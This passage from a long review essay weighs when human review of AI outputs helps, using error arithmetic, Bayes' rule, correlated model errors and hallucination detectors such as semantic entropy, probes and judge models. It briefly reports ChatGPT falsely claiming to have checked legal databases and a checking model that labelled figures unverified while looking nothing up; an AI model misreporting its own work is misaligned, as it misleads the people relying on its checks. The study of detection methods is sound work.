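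The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but also spoils a share f of its correct answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a reviewer corrects half the errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, she can spoil up to 5.6% of its correct answers before review adds more errors than it removes. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.5%, and a reviewer who still spoils 5% would raise the error rate from 1% to about 5.5%. An equally careful reviewer can therefore go from useful to harmful because the model has improved.

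Reviewers do change correct answers to wrong ones. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the essay's claim that about 75% of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, with the strongest effect among highly trained experts. So experience may protect doctors from bad AI advice partly by making them resist AI advice in general. The Kenyan clinicians, who seldom followed sound alerts in full, also fit this argument.

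The gap in accuracy between AI and doctors can be large. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that newer models have since replaced o3 and GPT-4. This probably strengthens the case for deferring to AI, since there is no reason to think that doctors have improved as quickly as the models. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Yet in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

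Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check their choice of studies, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### Where the argument for deference is weaker

The inequality counts every error equally, although some do far more damage than others. Suppose the model is wrong in 1% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of those errors but makes 2% of the correct answers wrong. In 1,000 cases she removes five errors and adds about 20. If the five would each have killed a patient and the 20 each lead to an unnecessary blood test, her review is well worth having, even though it lowers average accuracy.

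But people make grave errors too. Everett and colleagues found that AI reduced the number of cases on which doctors scored very low. Defending review on these grounds requires evidence that reviewers catch the worst errors in particular, and the trials of flawed advice do not suggest that they do. In the Pakistan trial, researchers deliberately planted errors in the advice, and the doctors still lost 14 points.

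Most of the evidence also comes from written or simulated cases, in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A model that scores 92% on such cases may do worse when a patient forgets to mention a drug. epocrates notes that the exchange of information between a model and its user is a known point of failure. Medical Economics reports that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some that used atypical cases.

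In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that better performance on such tasks doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but didn't clearly change how often treatment failed. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Ranji's point is fair, but the trial didn't test AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues could reply that the tool would have helped more if clinicians had followed it.

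The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, made a different argument in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want treatment from a language model. Patients' wishes are a good reason to keep doctors involved, but they don't show that doctors make diagnoses more accurate.

People and AI models tend to make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. This works best if each judges the case independently, but in practice they often don't. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's own analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first,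 and 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answers. Agreement in the second situation was therefore not independent confirmation of the doctor's opinion.

A reviewer may also have information that the model lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks much sicker than the notes indicate. The regional manager can telephone the building or open the inspector's report, and once she reads page 31 she will be right about the fire doors almost every time. On this question she is like the people who were good at identifying birds, and the 2024 analysis found that combinations of person and model did well when the person was the better performer. The case for deferring to the model is strongest when it and the reviewer must judge the same evidence and the model has done better on similar cases, but that is no reason to trust a summary over the document it summarises.

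### What long use does to skill and vigilance

A good reviewer may get worse over time if the model does most of the work. Medical Economics gives the example of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, whose own proficiency declined after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. That AI points out suspicious tissue on a screen and does not write text, so the finding shows that skills can fade, but not how quickly they would fade in people who review a language model's drafts.

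Emanuel and colleagues treat this loss of skill as another reason to rely on AI alone, because the gap between doctors and models will widen. It is also a reason for caution, because a hospital whose doctors can no longer diagnose unaided has nobody to take over when the system fails, or to notice that it has begun to fail. As reviewers lose skill, deferring to the AI also looks more sensible, which could make the loss seem justified.

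Learners may be especially exposed because they could miss the practice that builds the skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A junior doctor in that position would have little reason to ask for more training.

The experiments on flawed advice were too short to measure vigilance, which is harder to measure than skill. The doctors in Pakistan saw six cases each, with errors in half of them. A reviewer of a good model might see hundreds of correct outputs before a false one. The early correct suggestions in the mammogram study were meant to create trust, but the study didn't compare radiologists who had seen them with those who hadn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does note research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it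 later.

Long use can also teach people when to trust a model. Berger and colleagues examined three studies with records of every answer, and found that participants learned to follow the better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from. A person who pastes AI summaries into briefing notes may get no such signal for years, until someone checks the facts.

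## How much weight should a model's output carry?

Treating a model's output as "one input among several" has a precise meaning only when an organisation says what it uses the output for and how often the output is wrong in that use. Without those details, a manager could glance at an inspector's report, follow a model's summary anyway, and still claim to have treated the summary as one input.

### Four uses of an output

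A model's output is least risky when it is used as a lead, a suggestion about where to look. A doctor who cannot explain a patient's tiredness and darkened skin asks a model for possible causes. The list includes haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which the body stores too much iron, so she orders a blood test. She will base her diagnosis on the test, not on the model's output. If the lead is false, the patient has had an unnecessary blood test. Leads can still do harm by narrowing a search, as lists of five diagnoses seemed to do for the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

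A model's output becomes evidence when it changes how likely the decision-maker thinks something is. In a benefits office, for example, a model might flag claim files that seem to show undeclared earnings. The officer needs to know how often the flags are right to weigh one sensibly alongside payslips and the claimant's explanation.

A recommendation depends on values as well as facts. Whether to admit a patient with chest pain depends on the chance that he is having a heart attack and on how much a night in hospital would matter to him. A doctor may accept the model's estimate of the risk and still reject its recommendation because the patient is dying of cancer and wants to be at home. She can do this more easily if the output gives the estimate and the recommendation separately.

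The riskiest use is to let the model's output take effect as the decision, before any person reviews it. For example, a benefits system might suspend payments as soon as a model flags a file, leaving the claimant to appeal. An officer may eventually read the appeal, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

An organisation's description of how it uses a model may not match what its staff do. If officers confirm 999 of every 1,000 recommended suspensions after a few seconds each, the model is in effect deciding. The agreement rate alone doesn't prove this, because the recommendations might be good. Records of how long officers spend on each file and whether they open the payslips are more informative. The way an output is used can also change as people pass it on. The invented West Ham match would have been harmless as a lead to check, but West Midlands Police reported it as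 fact.

### What a flag is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose 2% of the benefits office's files contain undeclared earnings. The model flags 95% of those files, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 files, the results would be:

| | Undeclared earnings | No undeclared earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
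| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged files, about 28%, are true cases. A supplier could truthfully call this model 95% accurate, yet if an office suspended every flagged claim, 72% of the suspensions would be wrong.

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (chance of a flag if true ÷ chance of a flag if false)

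The odds before the flag are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The odds after the flag are therefore 19 to 49, a probability of 28% again. The likelihood ratio is the weight of the output, and 19 is high. Most flags are still wrong, but only because undeclared earnings are rare. In an office where 20% of files contained them, the same flag would be right 83% of the time, so one office can't assume its flags will be right as often as another's.

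A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. If unexplained bank payments are ten times as common in files with undeclared earnings as in files without them, finding them in a flagged file raises the odds to 190 to 49, a probability of about 80%. But this works only if the payments and the flag are separate evidence. If the model flagged the file because of those payments, the officer has counted them twice.

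The same reasoning applies to a sentence such as "All fire doors passed inspection in March." Its weight depends on how much more often the sentence appears when the doors passed than when they failed. Suppose one building in ten fails, and summaries state a pass for 98% of the buildings that passed and 4% of those that failed. Given the sentence, the chance that the doors failed falls from 10% to about 0.45%. The manager would have good evidence that the doors are sound, but she might still want to look at page 31.

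### When models agree

People who doubt one model's answer often ask another. Two models don't copy each other as the police documents did, but their errors are rarely independent either. If each is wrong on a share p of yes-or-no questions, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong on this share:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the user can't tell them from two right ones. When the models agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but 6% of the time with the correlation. Agreement still lowers the risk from the 10% of a single model, but the remaining risk is five times what the user might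 expect if they assumed the errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mix of tests, and 0.53 for models from the same provider. On a harder test, the average among the 15 models was 0.38.

When a question has several possible answers, models that get it wrong often choose the same wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong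 option 87% of the time.

Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k models and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between the nine models was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included sentences on which those people disagreed.

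Even when measured correctly, the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails together. If a third model joins the two above, with the same 10% error rate and the same correlation of 0.5 with each of them, all three could be wrong together on as few as 1% of questions or as many as 5.5%. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger group failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers. That was about 2.5 times as many shared failures as their pairwise correlations predicted.

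Medical tests show the same pattern. Basdemirci and Tassoker (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, gave three leading models of late 2025 a set of 233 exam questions. The models got five, eight and nine wrong, and all three missed the same four. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same question in only about one in 150 such exams. Basdemirci and Tassoker emphasise that the models also made different mistakes, and a majority vote scored 98.3%, against 97.9% for the best model. But the vote corrected only one of the best model's five errors. The official answer key could also be wrong on some of the four questions that all three models missed.

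In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, chosen because they expected models to fail them. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, whereas about six shared failures would be expected by chance at such high failure rates. It is more telling that the systems often failed in the same way. For example, all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, so a patient who took that X-ray to a second chatbot would have received the same false reassurance.

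A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. In the Colombian test, 15 models voting together scored 84.3% and the best one alone scored 90.5%, because weaker models that shared an error outvoted it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) therefore recommends choosing models partly for how much their errors differ. For the fire doors, the inspector's report is the available source that differs most from the models.

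Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. On questions where at least 80% of its answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. This shows that a model can be consistently wrong, but the figure is a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use because GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model and the questions were very hard.

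Agreement among models loses most of its remaining value if they confer. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three agents answer medical questions separately, read a joint report and vote again. When all three ended up agreeing on an English question, their answer was right 81% to 94% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had started split two to one. When only the dissenter had the correct answer, it switched to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases. A hospital that sees only the final vote cannot tell whether the agents agreed from the start, so it should record the answers they give before they confer.

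### When is a check worth its cost?

An organisation can't check everything with equal care. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that finding it would avoid, and C the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the organisation pays C and still loses p × (1 − d) × L through the errors it misses. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

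p × d × L > C

Suppose 2% of a model's summaries of benefit claims contain an error that would lead an officer to refuse a valid claim. Rereading the file costs £6 in staff time and finds 80% of these errors. A wrongful refusal costs £1,500, including the claimant's losses and the appeal. Rereading is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × £1,500 = £24, four times what it costs. If the error would only send a letter to the wrong department, at a cost of £50, rereading is worth 80p and the office should skip it.

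The chance of finding the error matters as much as the chance that there is one. If tired officers find only 20% of errors, the same check is worth £6, exactly what it costs. Officers may also turn correct decisions into wrong ones, as the previous section described. If rereading leads them to refuse 1% of the valid claims that were summarised correctly, that adds £14.70 to the cost of each check, but the check is still worthwhile. At 2%, it adds £29.40 and the check does more harm than good.

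A weak check can be useful if it takes little effort to run. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model answer each medical question eight times. On one set of questions, 13.4% of its unanimous answers were wrong. They then had the model search for evidence against its own answer and try again. Across their tests, this overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. At those rates, if 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, the check would overturn 19 to 36 wrong answers and 29 to 48 right ones. Accepting every change automatically could make the results worse. But between 28% and 55% of the changed answers would originally have been wrong, so a doctor with little time would do better to review those than a random sample.

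Often nobody can put a price on the harm. The manager can then use the rule in reverse to work out how bad the harm would have to be to justify the check. Phoning the building costs perhaps £5 in staff time and would almost certainly settle whether the doors passed, so take d as 0.95. With a 0.45% chance that the summary is wrong, the call is worthwhile if L exceeds 5 ÷ (0.0045 × 0.95), or about £1,170. She then only has to decide whether housing twelve frail people behind failed fire doors, allowing for how rarely fires occur, is worse than losing £1,170.

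Unknown error rates are harder to deal with. Published rates are a poor guide to a particular task, and *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) adds that unannounced updates can change a chatbot's reliability at any time. An office can measure the rate on its own files, but this takes a lot of work. If a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In the benefits example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 0.5%. The office would need about 600 summaries in a row without an error to be reasonably sure the rate was that low, and it might have to start again with a new version of the model.

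The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the check counts the whole loss. A benefits office pays the £6, but the claimant suffers most of the £1,500 loss. An office that counted only its own £100 of appeal costs would value the check at £1.60 and drop it. Some duties don't depend on this calculation. If the law gives a claimant the right to have a person consider her case, the office can't refuse because her claim is too small.

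### Testimony, instrument reading or hearsay?

A reader who doesn't know a model's error rate needs some other reason to believe the model's output. Philosophers have asked what kind of source a model is, because the answer affects when people may rely on it without independent proof.

People accept much testimony without proof. In Magnus's example, a student says they are from Vermont and he believes it, assuming the student knows and is sincere. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be sincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, agrees, and gives the example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she teaches, but would feel betrayed to learn she believed none of it. Pritchard considers a model closer to a thermometer than to a liar, because it isn't capable of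 betraying anyone. If he is right, the courtesy of taking someone at their word doesn't extend to models.

The case against treating a model's output as testimony doesn't depend on whether models have anything like beliefs, which is still disputed. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that a person who publicly asserts something should stake some reputation on it. If a model writes a false sentence about a fire door, it loses no reputation, and a manager can't hold it accountable. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) points out that people already treat AI output as testimony when they challenge, correct and cite it, but the fact that people do this doesn't justify it.

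People also rely on thermometers without proof, because somebody has tested them. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly be right at 25. Magnus found that a chatbot's accuracy on one topic didn't carry over to similar topics. In 2023 ChatGPT could answer fairly well about "inductive risk", a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science, but go badly wrong about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers name. That model is long out of date, but the pattern fits what Kalai and colleagues proved about facts that appear only once in the training text. If output is an instrument reading, people may rely on it only for the task, topic and version that somebody has tested. The benefits flag could meet that standard, but a summary of whatever document an assistant uploads probably couldn't.

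American rule-makers have tried to make a similar distinction. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes a proposed rule for federal courts that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses, but exempt "simple scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, after criticism of its scope. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects the comparisons to witnesses and to instruments, and treats beliefs acquired from chatbots as a separate category.

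Hearsay may be the most useful comparison for summaries. It is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it says, and courts distrust it because nobody can question the original speaker. The American rules define hearsay as a person's statement, so a model's output isn't strictly hearsay, but a summary has the same weakness. It may misreport what the inspector wrote, and questioning the model is no substitute for questioning the inspector. Magnus recounts that when a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, it replied that it had double-checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. On this view, a reader should go back to the original whenever one exists and the matter is serious.

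Pritchard goes further and argues that merely trusting a model can never give someone knowledge, even if the model is usually right. He distinguishes reliability from safety. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is reliable, but if a design flaw means that it nearly fails on every jump, it isn't safe. Similarly, if someone concludes that her lottery ticket has lost because the odds were long, she is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it until she reads the result in a newspaper. Pritchard thinks models are like the parachute, because they can easily produce falsehoods in surprising places.

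This seems too sweeping, because a model goes wrong much less easily on widely repeated facts than on one line of an inspection report. People must also often act without knowledge. A doctor who prescribes for a probable infection is doing her job properly. But Pritchard's distinction explains why a good success rate might not satisfy a claimant. Even if 98% of flags were right, an officer who had seen only the flag couldn't tell the claimant which earnings she had failed to declare. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with a model's help if they have independent support for its output, which the payslips would provide here.

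A person can also turn a model's output into testimony by adopting it. *AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) discusses how people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their behalf. When the assistant pastes the sentence about the fire doors into a briefing note under her own name, she is telling the manager that the doors passed. The manager may believe her as she would any colleague, and may also ask how the assistant knows. If the assistant can only answer that she read it in the summary, the manager again has only hearsay, and someone needs to check page 31.

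## Which checks find false outputs before anyone acts?

A reader can settle the question about the fire doors by checking page 31, because the inspector wrote that page without the model. Comparing an output with its source is therefore the strongest check available. Signals from the model, such as its stated confidence, are easier to get but can reflect the same mistakes.

### Checks against the source

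*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a simple way to check a reference. The reader follows the link or identifier, compares the title and authors, then compares the other details across indexes such as PubMed and Google Scholar. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar sequence with a team of agents. A person should review any reference that fails, because indexes have gaps and a formatting quirk can make a real article look invented.

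An automated checker can go badly wrong without that last step. In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced. Its author later found that his software had caused most of the failures, for instance by losing spaces when it read the PDF files. In the corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) read the references from the papers' source files instead and found that 13 of 9,012, or 0.14%, were fabricated.

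The automated first pass flagged 49 references as suspicious, but only five of them were among the 13 fabrications. It missed the other eight because their titles resembled real ones. Nine of the 13 mixed parts of real publications with invented details. Two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a reader who clicked the link would have reached a real paper on the right subject. İlter found that an automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and that finding the rest required reading the entries.

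Even a perfect lookup shows only that a source exists. In an invented example, a doctor asks a model whether Mrs Webb, who is 81 and has advanced kidney disease, should switch to a newer drug that prevents blood clots. The model writes:

> Harlow's 2021 trial of 412 patients over 75 found 40% fewer strokes with the newer drug than with the standard one. Harlow concluded that the newer drug "should be preferred in older patients". Mrs Webb would therefore benefit from switching.

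In this example Harlow's article is real, and the paragraph passes the quickest checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the article exist? | Yes, with the right author, year and number of patients |
| Is the 40% correct? | Yes, 6 strokes against 10 in two groups of 206 |
| Do the quoted words appear? | Yes, but the sentence continues "with normal kidney function" |
| Did the trial include patients like Mrs Webb? | No, it excluded anyone with advanced kidney disease |

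The article gives the doctor no reason to switch, and the exclusion may even mean the drug is dangerous for Mrs Webb. With so few strokes, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. A program that searches for the quoted words would find a match, so whoever checks a quotation should read the whole sentence and those around it. To check the claim itself, the doctor has to find out who was in the trial.

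Software can help with this, but it is not reliable enough to replace the reader. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that finds a cited paper, locates the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the claim. In a test with eight manuscripts, its verdicts were right 71% of the time. It could obtain a free full text for only 57.6% of references, and it located the right evidence 98% of the time in abstracts but only 68% of the time in full texts. Mrs Webb's doctor would need the full text, because abstracts often leave out the list of excluded patients.

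Figures also need to be checked against their source, because recalculating a percentage exposes bad arithmetic but can't show that the numbers came from the wrong year. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how much access to the source helps a checker. One model drafted short briefs with nine figures from three companies' official filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then checked the drafts. It caught none of the errors without access to the filings, 32% when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with all nine.

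When no single document holds the answer, a model with a search tool can look for evidence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Claude 4 Sonnet could check names, dates and citations against the web. The model found 80.6% of the errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 details were false, it would flag about 40 of them along with 150 true ones. A newer model would probably do better, but a reviewer would still need to know its false alarm rate before acting on a flag.

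For many decisions, the best source for checking a model's output is the original record or the person who keeps it. For example, an officer can query the payments database, and a manager can phone the building. A web page is a poor substitute if it may have copied the model's claim.

Checking each claim also misses whatever the output leaves out. To catch an omission, someone has to start from the source, or from a list of what the decision requires, and look for what is missing.

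### Signals from the model

An easy way to find unstable answers is to ask the model the same question again. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which covers what regulated firms should test before adopting AI, recommends running the same input three times. If the model gives three different dates for one inspection, at least two are wrong. But different wordings can mean the same thing, so a program that compares the answers word by word will report disagreements that don't exist.

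Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. A second program or model judged whether two answers implied each other, and those that did went in the same group. For example, "In March" and "The test took place in March" would share a group.

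Suppose someone asks a model, without giving it the inspector's report, when the inspector tested the fire doors. Six of the ten answers mean March, three mean April and one means June. The groups' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the simplest version of the method, for which *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, the entropy is the sum of each share multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed:

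H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten different months would score ln 10, or about 2.30. If the program counted wordings instead of meanings, ten different ways of saying "March" would also score 2.30. The system flags the answer or withholds it if the score exceeds a threshold the deployer has chosen.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, grouped the new answers to those questions by meaning, and measured their entropy. The grouping can be too strict. In one example, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly classified the model as uncertain.

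Researchers usually grade detectors of false outputs by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In 2024, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. This was an advance, but the tests used LLaMA 2 and other models of its generation, and later tests have been less favourable.

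Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 sets of tasks. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four of the detectors across four open models from the Llama and Qwen families:

| Signal | Answering questions | Answering from retrieved documents | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
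| The model rates its own answer true or false | 0.68–0.77 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.59–0.64 |
| A trained probe of internal activity (SAPLMA) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |

For summaries, stated confidence and semantic entropy were little better than guessing at identifying false outputs. This makes sense for an error like the one about the fire doors, because if a model misreads a sentence the same way every time, all ten samples will contain the same mistake and the entropy will be zero. Semantic entropy also takes more computation, because the model has to write several answers for each one that somebody uses.

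Combining signals helps detect false outputs. On a different set of tests, *BEACON* (2026) scored 0.825 with 31 signals, while semantic entropy alone scored 0.595. The combination still rates a false answer as less likely to be false than a true one about one time in six.

In long answers, checks based on semantic entropy can miss false claims that follow an earlier one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied small Qwen3 models and compared the first false claim in a run with those that came straight after it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. For example, once a model has invented a clinic, it may name the clinic's director and opening date with little sign of uncertainty. A reviewer who finds one invented detail should therefore distrust the sentences after it, even if the software hasn't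 flagged them.

The probe in the last row of the table reads the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers collect answers labelled true or false, then train a simple classifier to use that activity to tell them apart. Obeso and colleagues built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. On Llama-3.3-70B the best probe scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, and the simplest type added almost no computing time. These probes were trained to detect false claims about the world, not summaries that contradict their source. A deployer can add a probe only to a model whose internal activity it can read, which usually rules out commercial chatbots unless the provider builds the probe.

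High scores for probes also call for caution. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods and found that four of its six sets of test questions put the answer in the model's input. On one of these four, a program that only compared wording and used nothing from inside the model scored 0.98. Trained probes still reached 0.91 on a set where models wrote freely. But on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, no better than chance.

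This conflicts with the table, because Li and colleagues also used RAGTruth for their column on retrieved documents, and SAPLMA scored at least 0.70 there. The labels may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide which answers were false, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used human experts' judgements. The set on which their probes scored 0.91 also had labels from an automatic grader. Probes may therefore be partly learning to predict what another model would call false. Organisations that want to use a probe should test it on their own documents, with labels from people who have read them.

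Most of these tests used open models well behind today's best, so the exact scores may not carry over. The results support using such signals to decide what a reviewer reads first, but they are too weak to justify leaving unflagged text unread when the decision is material.

### A second model as judge

A different model can read the whole output for errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models.

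*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports similar results for other subjects. The best systems caught 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two open models tuned specifically to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3%, so a tool's description is a poor guide to how well it finds errors.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. No system flagged the omission, though a careful human reviewer might have.

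Combining critics also gives the human reviewer more to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made over 3,600, including duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms, since the original papers had flaws of their own. At 51 comments per paper, even the best system would leave an editor with hours of work.

Whether a checking model catches an error can depend more on what it has been told about the draft than on its ability. In another part of his experiment, Lijo told the model that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. It skipped all lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was given the true rate, no errors got through. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified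 but still checked nothing. Whenever it did open a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief.

An organisation should therefore require the judge to open the source for every important claim, and should check the log to confirm that it did. The judge should flag errors without rewriting the text, because when Jamshidi and colleagues let agents revise each other's answers, the revisions removed true statements along with false ones.

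A separate judge model can also add cost without reducing errors. Lijo compared Sonnet working alone with a cheap model whose output Sonnet checked. Neither setup let an error through, but the one with the judge cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### Designing the human review

Human reviewers often skip the source too, so researchers have tried measures that make them think before accepting an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Doctors and pilots have long used such measures in the form of checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw ordinary explanations, but they often found the most effective measures the most frustrating.

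A reviewer who forms a judgement before seeing the output has something to compare it with, but that isn't enough alone. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult logic questions, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong half the time. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but it would have reached 62.1% if people had chosen correctly whenever either their first answer or GPT-4o's was right. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show how much that step helped.

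Bo and colleagues also tested three ways of presenting the advice. One group saw a standing reminder to verify it, another saw the model's less probable words highlighted in red, and a third saw reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. All three made people less likely to follow wrong advice on the logic questions, but only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad. None improved that balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. People also took significantly longer when the answer was withheld.

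The one-line reminder worked surprisingly well, but its effect may not last. Participants answered only four questions each, and the researchers warn that people learn to ignore a message they see every day. The red highlighting marks words to which the model assigned a low probability, which may only mean that another phrase would have fitted as well. If Chakrabarti's results hold for larger models, the highlighting would also tend to miss false claims that follow an earlier false claim. A more useful highlight would mark the claims on which the decision depends and link each to its source.

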